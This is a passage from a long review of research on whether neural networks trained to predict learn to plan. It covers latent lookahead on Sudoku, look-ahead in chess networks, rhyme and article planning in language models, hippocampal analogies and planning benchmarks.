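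Unlike copying links, backward tracing works out something about the end of the path before choosing the beginning. But it follows only one path, so it does not compare possible futures. It works because only one link leads into each point. On a street map, where several streets lead into most corners, a network working backwards would again have to deal with alternatives.

### Extra steps before the answer

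Another approach gives the network more time to compute. In a small Sudoku, the first empty cell might allow 1 or 3, while a later cell in the same row allows only 3. The first cell must then be 1, but a model that fills the cells in order has to choose the first cell's number before it fills the later one.

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained networks to take extra steps at such points, a method they call *latent lookahead*. Before it writes a token, the network feeds its final activity back in as input several times. They train each extra step to predict one of the coming tokens, and later steps can revise earlier ones. The training also uses no reward. They compared the method with ordinary training and with "pause" tokens, which give the network extra positions to compute in but do not require it to predict future tokens there. All the networks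 had two layers.

| Method | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | Which of two points can be reached? | 7×7 maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 78.0% | 12.5% | 80.5% | 18.5% |
| Pause tokens | 86.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 19.5% |
| Latent lookahead | 93.5% | 35.5% | 91.8% | 21.5% |

The maze result is weak, because the test contained 200 mazes and the gain over ordinary training amounts to six of them.

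On the small Sudoku, an ordinary network scored 78% with two layers and only 80% with 32. A two-layer network using latent lookahead, with about the same amount of computation as the 32-layer one, scored 89%. These networks seem to have been limited less by their number of layers than by what they had learned to do with them. But they trained on only 1,800 small puzzles, which may have been too few for a deep network to learn to use all its layers.

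Noci and colleagues also translated the extra steps into probabilities for each digit. Some steps gave weight to several digits, and the prediction for the first token became more certain over the steps. They interpret this as the network exploring several continuations, but a network that was merely unsure between 1 and 3 would show the same pattern. To tell the difference, researchers could check whether the network's activity also contains what each digit would mean for later cells. When Noci and colleagues added the method to two small pretrained language models, results on mathematics and logic were mixed and about as good overall as with ordinary finetuning.

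### Rules that make search unnecessary

A network can also do well at a puzzle by learning a rule that doesn't require comparing alternatives. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, examined an eight-layer transformer trained on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. It organised its information by rows, columns and boxes instead of by single cells. In the last layer, they found neurons that each respond when only one digit remains possible for a particular cell and raise that digit's probability. A solver that always fills such a cell next never has to compare digits.

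A network can find a path without searching. The model in *Spectral Journey* finds shortest paths by comparing distances between the vectors it has learned for links. The same paper describes work by Khona and colleagues in which models compared the vectors of points instead. Both rely on a stored measure of closeness, as transformers did on memorised graphs, so they do not need to work out where each option leads.

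Studies of maze-solving transformers have mostly found internal maps of the maze. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) summarises two such studies. Nolte and colleagues found that the activity at a single token can encode all the maze's connections, and that some attention heads follow these connections. Spies and colleagues found representations of the maze that causally affect the output. A network needs such knowledge to search, but it could also use it to follow a simple rule.

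*TACIT* (2026) tested more directly how a solution arises. Its network gradually turns a picture of a maze into one with the path drawn in. If the network explored outwards from the entrance, the first part of the path should appear before the last. In all 20 mazes, the beginning, middle and end appeared at the same stage. *TACIT* presents this as evidence against step-by-step search, but a network might work out the path step by step internally before any of it shows in the picture. Parallel search would also fit this result, since the spacetime attractor of Jensen and colleagues settles on all parts of a route together.

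A better test would use dead ends. A network that searches should represent a promising dead end before rejecting it. If researchers changed the network's activity so that it represented the dead end as open, the network should output that route instead.

### Looking ahead in chess

In chess, networks do look several moves ahead within one pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the neural network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the search program it is normally combined with. The network has 15 layers, treats each square of the board as a token, and gives a probability for every legal move after a single pass. It still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

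The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a smaller one does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, h4 should already matter when it chooses the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to each board that altered the best move, then copied the network's activity from the changed board into the original, one square at a time. Copying it into the destination square of White's second move typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the destination of the first move, the most influential other square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

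One attention head often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. When the researchers removed this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, the effect in more than a tenth of puzzles was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe could also read the destination of White's second move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

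This is good evidence that the network represents a later move and uses it to choose its current move. The evidence applies to hard puzzles that the network solves, and perhaps not to ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares it with other lines.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for such a comparison in the same network. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. When Cruz disturbed the activity at the square where one line would continue, the network often became more likely to choose the first move of the other line. One would expect this if the network worked out both lines and chose the better one.

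This is the closest result so far to true search, though the network's comparison of the moves may be very simple. The network scores each move and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so lowering one move's score raises the other's probability. More importantly, a move's score depends on how its line continues, even for a move the network may reject. If the network works out those continuations, this is a shallow form of parallel search. Cruz acknowledges that it might instead be sophisticated pattern matching. Cruz also found effects up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, although they were weak that far ahead.

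In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the activity of a newer Leela network into simpler features and found those with the most influence on each move. For the top two moves in a position, the sets of influential features overlapped by only 7%. This suggests that the network evaluates moves in parallel, but it could do so without looking ahead. The network's design also encourages separate evaluation, because each move's score comes from the activity at the squares where the move starts and ends.

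In one of their examples, White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 29%, less than the 36% it gave to a capture with a pawn. When the researchers copied in a signal that marks a square as defended by the opponent's rook, the probability of the queen move fell to 9%. The network therefore takes possible defences into account but does not reliably choose a winning move, even when the win is immediate.

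In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found many similar failures in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They calculated which move the network would make if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, and a probe could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The last layers shifted towards quieter moves that keep the player's own king safe. When the researchers pushed the network's activity the other way, it solved 72% of these puzzles.

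The network also estimates who is winning in a position. In 97% of the failed puzzles, this estimate was better after the right move than after the move the network chose. A search program that looked one move ahead and used these estimates would therefore have ranked the right move above the network's choice. The network's final choice also reflects general habits of play, which can outweigh any comparison it makes within one pass.

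### Learning from the results of search

This chess evidence tells us only a limited amount about ordinary predictors, because Leela's network learns from the results of a search. The full engine plays the training games, and its search program explores many continuations before each move. The network learns to predict how much the search explored each possible move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that the newer network also learns only by imitating these records, without ongoing reinforcement learning.

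Strictly speaking, Leela's network is a pure predictor. But each training example contains the result of comparing many lines of play, so the network is directly trained to produce in one pass what the search took many steps to find. Sandmann and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the puzzles the network had failed to solve. On average, 93% of the search went to the right move, and the network would have had to predict that result if these positions had come up in training.

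A model trained on text or logs of walks gets much less help. Its training data show what people did, including their mistakes, but usually not the options they rejected. A fairer test would train a network only on human players' moves and repeat Cruz's experiment with two good lines. Human players look ahead too, but their games record only the moves they chose. If disturbing the continuation of one line still shifted the network towards the other, that would be much better evidence that a network can learn to compare futures by predicting people's choices.

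## Do language models choose words with a later outcome in mind?

Current language models plan well when they can write out their reasoning, as they did with the pictures of mazes. It is less clear whether they also plan silently, choosing a word to fit one that comes later. If a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", it may have already chosen "accountant", or it may have picked "an" because it is a common continuation.

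### Why reading a future word is not enough

A probe can often predict a later word from a model's internal activity, but this does not show that the model plans. For example, when a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe might predict the 12 that comes later, even though the model does not use 12 to choose 8 as the next number.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in real models. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Before some of the models had written a word, a probe could predict fairly well which of four common animals would appear. The researchers then replaced all the activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The models also did little to prepare for the animal. One wrote about "a small,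 curious fox", but that description would fit many other animals.

This is why Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions. The representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, which they call *forward planning*, and it must also shape the words leading up to it, which they call *backward planning*. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so this example would meet only the first condition.

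The choice between "a" and "an" is a better test because it depends on the word after it. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that a probe of the late layers, applied where models choose the article, had the word after the article in its top five predictions about 90% of the time. The probe did much worse at random positions in the text. To find out whether the coming word determines the article, researchers have to change the model's representation of that word.

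### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen did this with five Qwen-3 models of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They wrote descriptions of 458 jobs and objects and stopped each prompt just before the article. Of the answers, 353 needed "a" and 105 needed "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80% of them.

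To see how, the researchers used *transcoders*, which break a layer's activity down into many simpler features, each ideally standing for one concept. Before the 14B model wrote "an", features for "accountant" were already active, and they strengthened other features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made the model less likely to write "an" in cases it had originally got right. Multiplying those features' activity by five made it much more likely to write "an" in cases it had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on "a", which seems to be the models' default. Boosting random features did not help.

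The "accountant" feature must promote "an" mostly through intermediate steps rather than directly, because changing the planned word's features had much less effect when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed. The model would need no plan if it treated "an accountant" as a single unit, but they think this unlikely because they found similar features in a second task. In that task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", and it needs the result of the subtraction to choose between "is" and "are".

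The second task also shows that a model can calculate a number correctly without using it to choose the verb that comes before it. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters mostly failed to write "is", but they still subtracted correctly, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

The 4B and 8B models had partly formed mechanisms for choosing the article. Far more features for the coming noun were active when they correctly wrote "an" than when they failed to. Boosting those features often corrected the mistake, so the connections from the noun features to the article were already in place. This resembles a latent capacity to plan, but the researchers supplied the plan by selecting features for the right noun, and the models only had to produce the matching article.

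The ability did not extend evenly to other languages. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model got more than 60% of the feminine cases right, and the researchers found few features for the coming noun. They also tried ten sentences in Chinese, which puts a measure word before a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the matching measure word in up to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did better. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, for tasks common enough in training, rather than learning one general method.

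### Rhymes at the end of the next line

Rhyming couplets require a model to look further ahead. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the ending. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

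This meets both conditions over a whole line. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model did not always plan or because their method missed some plans. Haiku is also a commercial assistant, so it was not trained only to predict.

A newer tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the translations for Claude Opus 4.6 mention "rabbit" as the planned rhyme before the model writes it. This alone shows only that the word can be decoded from the model's activity. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, editing such translations has changed the model's output in specific examples, but the translations can contain false claims.

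Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in Qwen-3 and found much less. The 14B model completed about 60% of couplets with an exact rhyme. It generally showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending caused it to retrieve the needed sound from the first line. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

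They then tested for backward planning. If the model had written the middle of the new line to suit the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more easily after the new middle than after the original one. It did about equally well after both.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. To change a planned rhyme, they averaged a model's activity over many first lines ending in one sound, did the same for another sound, and added the difference at a single position at the end of a new first line. Nearly all the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. For example, one model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring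 above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the same model to complete what was left. Even without the first line, all the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. The words before the rhyme must have made it more likely, as "golden" makes "light" more likely. In lines written under steering, the earlier words made the new rhyme more likely in the same way.

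The different tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which could have hidden a smaller contribution from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the line to be rhymed, so a small contribution was easier to detect. But their test cannot show how early in the line that contribution began, because the model may have prepared for the rhyme only in the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, which they examined most closely, the two attention heads that carried the rhyme forward mattered mostly near the end of the line.

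Hanna and Ameisen also found some short-range planning of this kind. They boosted features that promote a particular word while models continued the openings of children's stories. Larger models sometimes led up to the word with a suitable phrase, such as "in the night" or "a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the words before it.

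The open models also seem to plan for a sound more than for a specific word. Maar and colleagues tried to make a model end a line with "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, but could change the chosen word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. Steering between sounds worked much better. Haiku, by contrast, had features for the specific word "rabbit".

### A plan or a second look?

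A model that has to rhyme with "fright" can attend to that word later. If researchers change the activity at "fright", they may only be changing what the model retrieves from it, much like editing the prompt. Intervening at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have carried forward any rhyme represented there.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared these two positions in Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the model's activity at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In ordinary text, probes predicting the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency. In couplets they did far better, and in the largest model of each family they predicted the rhyme clearly better from the line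 break than from the word after it.

The researchers then tested whether the models used this information. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". While a model was continuing the first version, they copied in its activity from the second, at one position only, and counted how often the line then rhymed with "fear". These are the results of copying the activity in all layers at once:

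| Model | Rhyme redirected from the last word | Rhyme redirected from the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Copying a single layer at the line break redirected up to 63% of the lines in Gemma-3-27B (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). In this model, the rhyme's influence moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads are responsible for most of this shift, and changing only what they carried reproduced 90% of the single-layer effect. In the other models, the rhyme was present at the line break but had almost no effect on the output, as with the animals in the children's stories.

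Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, a smaller model that Ma and Rui did not test. Neither study establishes what explains the difference between models, but it cannot be size alone, because a 9B model uses the line break and a 70B model does not.

The result for Gemma-3-27B is evidence only of forward planning. Ma and Rui supplied the first few words of the second line and checked how it ended, so they did not measure whether the model adapted the middle. The near-zero results also do not show that the other models never plan. Those models could retrieve the sound from the first line a few words before the second line ends and choose a phrase that leads up to it, which would be enough to pass Maar's test.

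### Planning in code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applied similar conditions to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. Given the same line about the carrot, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". None of the features for "habit" affected the model's choices until the last word, so it had improvised the rhyme. Two models can therefore write equally good couplets in different ways.

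The same model did plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the finished line has to use the number 1 to refer to the second item. A feature for "1" was active when the model wrote a comma several tokens before that number. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the instruction to sort by the second item, and the program failed.

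The researchers examined 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest unclassified. In some unclassified cases the suppression had reduced the output to nonsense, which would prevent the later word from appearing whether or not the model had planned it.

### What prediction alone can teach

Most of the detailed evidence, including the main Qwen-3 experiments, comes from instruction-tuned models. In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions on two of their tasks. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models were slightly better than the tuned ones at writing "an". They were much worse at writing "is" when one animal was left, and only the tuned models eventually did this reliably. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the first task resembles pretraining text and that the second involves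 arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. This comparison covered only what the models wrote, so their evidence about internal features still comes from tuned models.

The other studies provide more direct evidence. Maar and colleagues found both kinds of planning in base models, although it was usually weaker than in the tuned versions. In the programming study, the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The researchers had selected tasks that the tuned version solved, so the comparison favours that version. The base model also had features for later tokens that influenced the words in between, and some of its failures came from planning for the wrong token. Instruction tuning seems to improve an ability that models already learn from prediction.

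This is not surprising for "a" and "an", because the article is itself the next token, and a model that works out the coming noun will predict the article better. Similarly, if the poet who wrote a couplet chose "golden" in order to reach "light", a model that expects "light" is more likely to predict "golden". But many words could fit in the middle of a line, so knowing the rhyme improves the prediction of each only a little. Next-token training also supplies the correct earlier words, as it does with star graphs, so a model that would have missed "an" can read it before predicting "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models therefore learn to plan only after they have exhausted easier ways to improve. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may encourage planning more strongly, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

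### One later word or several outcomes?

A model can write towards a single outcome without considering others. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models write a sentence of a set length that ends in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". The models almost always got the length exactly right up to ten words, and their median error at 24 words was still less than four. The outcome shapes the whole sentence, but the prompt supplies it, so the model does not have to compare it with others.

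In most of the other experiments, the model chooses the later word itself, but the evidence is similar. It shows that one representation leads to one word, and sometimes to the words before it, which is latent planning without search.

Haiku's couplet comes closest to search because "rabbit" and "habit" were both active before the line began. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this as some evidence for a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting. Gemma-2-2B, a base model, did something similar when it had to write a formula. It had features for both a "2" that belonged to the right answer and a minus sign that led to a wrong one. It wrote the wrong formula until researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, and then it wrote the correct one.

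These models represented more than one possible continuation. But suppressing the stronger of two candidates will usually make the model produce the weaker one, however it arrived at them. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", and "rabbit" also goes with carrots, so associations like these could activate both words and make "rabbit" the stronger. To compare outcomes, the model would have to represent something about the line each word would require. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it defines an unchosen alternative as a continuation that belongs to an action the model does not take.

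The chess experiments went further, because Cruz disturbed the later moves of one line of play and the network shifted towards the other. An equivalent test with a couplet would leave "rabbit" and "habit" equally active at the line break but make a sensible line ending in "rabbit" harder to write. A model that compares the two possible lines should then write towards "habit" from the first word, whereas one that has only committed to the stronger rhyme should still start towards "rabbit" and have difficulty completing the line sensibly.

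## How far can conclusions about brains be carried over to trained networks?

Some researchers expected language models to plan partly because transformers resemble the hippocampus. The reasoning behind this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Brains use predictive maps.
2. These maps support planning in brains.
3. Networks trained only to predict form similar maps.
4. Therefore, networks trained only to predict can plan.

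### Testing the premises

Evidence for the first premise comes from recordings, brain scans and people's choices. In *Memory and Planning in Brains and Machines*, Momennejad (2024) takes it to support a set of maps whose horizons lengthen towards the front of the hippocampus and of the prefrontal cortex. In one of the studies behind this view, people navigated in virtual reality, and longer horizons were associated with goal-directed travel. Nearly all such evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish whether brains use these maps. If Momennejad is right about the range of horizons, a network with one map at one horizon has only part of what a brain has.

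The second premise is ambiguous, because "support" could mean that planning uses the map or that the map is enough for planning. The conclusion requires the second meaning, but the evidence from brain damage fits only the first, since rats with prefrontal damage remembered places but did not head for the platform's next position.

The best evidence for the third premise comes from probes and interventions in the taxi and graph models. Some of these networks have maps, but a map can resemble the brain's in the information it holds, in how it arranges that information, or in its role in choosing actions. The last similarity matters most for planning and has the least evidence.

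The conclusion is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the network uses its map (the use claim) or that it searches over reachable outcomes (the search claim). Researchers have already shown the use claim directly in small worlds, so the comparison with brains adds nothing to the case for it. The premises don't establish the search claim, because brains may plan by combining their maps with something the network lacks. The analogy can still make the search claim more likely, depending on how much brains and networks have in common.

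### The link between transformers and a hippocampal model

The strongest reason to take the analogy seriously is mathematical. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) compares a transformer with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and the cortex around it. Both learn to predict what they will see next while moving around a grid. Suppose either model sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it then goes west, it should predict the cat. It has never made that move from the pig before, so it has to know that these four moves lead back to the start. It learns this rule, which holds on every grid, by training on many grids.

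The hippocampal model keeps a code $g_t$ for its current location and updates the code after each move $a$:

$$g_{t+1}=\sigma(g_t W_a)$$

$W_a$ is a matrix learned for that move, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The model also stores each thing it sees together with the code for the place where it saw it. To make a prediction, it works out the code for its next location and retrieves what it saw where the code was similar. If retrieval takes a single step, it comes down to the first of these formulas, and the transformer uses the second:

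$$\hat x_t=\alpha\sum_{\tau<t}(g_t\cdot g_\tau)\,x_\tau,\qquad \hat x_t=\sum_{\tau<t}\mathrm{softmax}_\tau\!\left(\frac{g_t\cdot g_\tau}{\sqrt d}\right)x_\tau$$

Here $x_\tau$ is the observation at time τ, α is a constant and $d$ is the length of the code. Both formulas add up past observations, giving more weight to those from places that match the current one. The softmax also makes the weights sum to one. After the move west, the code matches the one for the first location, so the cat gets most of the weight. The location code serves as the transformer's *position encoding*, which normally marks each token's place in a sequence.

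Whittington and colleagues had to modify the transformer to get this match. Its attention compared only location codes and retrieved only observations, and the model learned to update the codes from its moves. Training only on prediction made some parts of the code active in a grid pattern across the space and others in bands, much like cells in the entorhinal cortex. The units that computed the attention weights behaved like place cells.

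The mathematical link is better evidence than a visual resemblance between firing patterns, because the equations explain why the patterns should be alike. But the link is to a simplified model of the hippocampus. An ordinary language model typically uses position encodings that count along a line, and its attention mixes position with content. More importantly for planning, the equations cover only keeping track of a location and recalling what was there. Given a move, such as going west, they can predict the result, but they don't cover how to choose the move.

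It is also unclear which part of the brain a language model should resemble. Whittington and colleagues point out that people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, and suggest that transformers may also model language areas in the cortex. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) still compares the function of transformers with that of the hippocampus, but treats each as one component of a larger system. On that view, we should not expect either to plan on its own.

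### Similar activity, different uses

Training networks to predict can also produce something like replay. *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (2026) describes networks that learn to predict variables such as their own position from imperfect observations. When these networks receive no input, noise drives them through sequences of activity within the same range as when they track a path. This supports the third premise but weakens the step to the conclusion. The sequences are not directed at a goal, so a network can produce replay without planning, even though replay is one of the main candidates for planning activity in rats.

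Training by reward can also produce hippocampus-like codes. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) rewarded an agent for finding a hidden goal in a virtual maze. The agent had a built-in circuit that passes each input along a chain of units, and many units developed place fields. Scrambling the outputs of the 32 units most informative about location more than doubled the average length of the agent's route, while scrambling the 32 least informative did no harm. But a different network, which received richer visual input, reached the goal in 93% of attempts without such localised fields. So place fields aren't evidence that a network was trained to predict, and a network can find its way without them.

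A model trained only to predict can form a better map than one trained to reach goals. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained versions of GPT-2 on grids. The version that only predicted random walks formed a map that, by the middle layers, no longer depended on the earlier directions in the model's input. The versions trained to produce shortest paths kept relying on those directions in every layer.

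### Whose habits does a text record?

An animal's map reflects its own habits, whereas a language model learns from millions of writers with different aims. Suppose half the walkers who reach a certain corner always turn left to an office and the other half always turn right to a school. A single table for all of them would give each turn an even chance, which is wrong for every individual walker. A good predictor would use the earlier part of a walk to infer the type of walker, so it might learn something like a collection of policies. Generalised policy improvement also relies on a collection of policies, but it chooses among them by expected reward, while a predictor uses whichever best fits the text so far.

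Hunger also gives a rat a reason to use what it knows to find food, while a pure predictor has to get its goal from the prompt. An animal can also try an action to see what it does. A predictor that learns from logs may confuse the effect of an action with luck, as at the railway crossing.

Current models seem to be worse at gathering information than at using it. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models explore rooms of objects and then answer questions about the layout. In the version with images, GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% when it received a ready-made record of exploration and 46.0% when it had to explore the rooms itself. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell much less, from 60.5% to 57.3%. Simple programs covered the rooms in about nine steps, while the models took at least 14 and learned no more. When the researchers moved objects, the models often kept reporting the old positions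 even after seeing the new ones. They seem to have been relying on an outdated map, but misreading the images may have contributed, since the problem was worse with images than with text. The models were also trained on more than prediction, so these results are only weak evidence of what models can learn from prediction alone.

Learning from many writers has an advantage over learning as a single animal because a varied collection of texts covers many more of the possible moves. A rat rarely finds out about paths it has no reason to take. The taxi models also benefited from variety, since only training on random walks produced a good street map.

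### Tolman's tests for language models

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tests the analogy by turning experiments on human planning into written puzzles. In one, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to a chest with 10 dollars in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to 50 dollars in room 6. The model has to choose between rooms 1 and 2. The puzzle then changes. For example, room 3 may now lead to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, which makes room 1 the better choice.

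The researchers tested eight language models on six layouts, using rooms, social ties and objects as settings. These are average scores for two of the models, where 1 is perfect:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal one step away | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Goal two steps away | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Goal three steps away | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Goal at varying distances, up to the longest in the layout | 0.31 | 0.47 |
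| Changed rewards | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Changed transitions | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Changed rewards that call for a new policy | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The scores don't show the pattern expected of a successor representation, which should do far better with changed rewards than with changed transitions. A guess is right half the time in the simplest layout, so some of the middling scores may reflect guessing. The prompts also described the whole layout, so the puzzles tested whether a model could work from a description, not whether it could use a map it had built up in training.

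In layouts with dense clusters of connections, the models could list which rooms were connected but still invented connections, took long routes or went in loops. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models did not understand cognitive maps and could not plan without help. However, a model that can list the connections has at least some of the information needed to plan, so some of these failures may have come from how the models used that information.

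Later models do far better on comparable and much harder tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without outside tools on 360 new planning problems, some of which needed more than 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 234. With every meaningful name replaced by random letters, Gemini still solved 231. It recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle, but it also did nearly as well as before on the other four.

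Adding an external planning pipeline to a model can still help. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), this raised GPT-5-mini's average on an easier set of problems from 77% to 92%, but Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% with or without it.

So a language model can plan without a separate part built to imitate the hippocampus or prefrontal cortex. But this doesn't show that training on prediction gave the models this ability. They wrote out long chains of reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement mainly to special training on problems that require reasoning. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 can't isolate the effect of that training, because the models may differ in other ways.

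### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a link between maps and planning that doesn't rely on any likeness to brains. Their theorem covers agents in a finite world that they can fully observe, where the rules stay the same and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives goals made of up to $n$ subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. An observer who sees only what the agent does for each goal can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

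$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If a move works half the time and the agent handles goals of 51 steps as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent is guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success, the same bound requires goals of 101 steps. In a town where a given turn always leads to the same corner, $P$ is 0 or 1 and the error is zero.

The observer learns these probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the barrier at the railway crossing is up three times in ten. The observer asks the agent to choose between finding it up at most twice in ten visits and finding it up more often than that. The first outcome has a 38% chance, so a capable agent chooses the second. Raising the limit to three gives the first outcome a 65% chance, and the agent switches. The observer can estimate roughly how often the barrier is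 up from the limit at which the agent switches.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models still had a low average error. This error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the theorem to worlds that an agent can only partly observe.

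The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that an agent capable of reaching goals must have a model of its environment. The argument from brains needs the converse, that an agent with such a model can reach goals, which is false. A street atlas contains a map but cannot reach goals, and Dedieu's transformer needed a separate program to find short routes with its map. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could have a good model and still plan badly. The theorem also doesn't show that a capable agent searches. An agent with an enormous table of the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, because an observer could recover the model from the table.

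The theorem is more useful for showing that a network is not a general agent. If a network's choices imply streets that don't exist, it can't be a general agent in that town, however well it does on familiar trips. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing any transition probabilities. A next-token predictor may still have a map, and its outputs can reveal transitions directly because they are probabilities of what comes next.

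### Planning learned from reward

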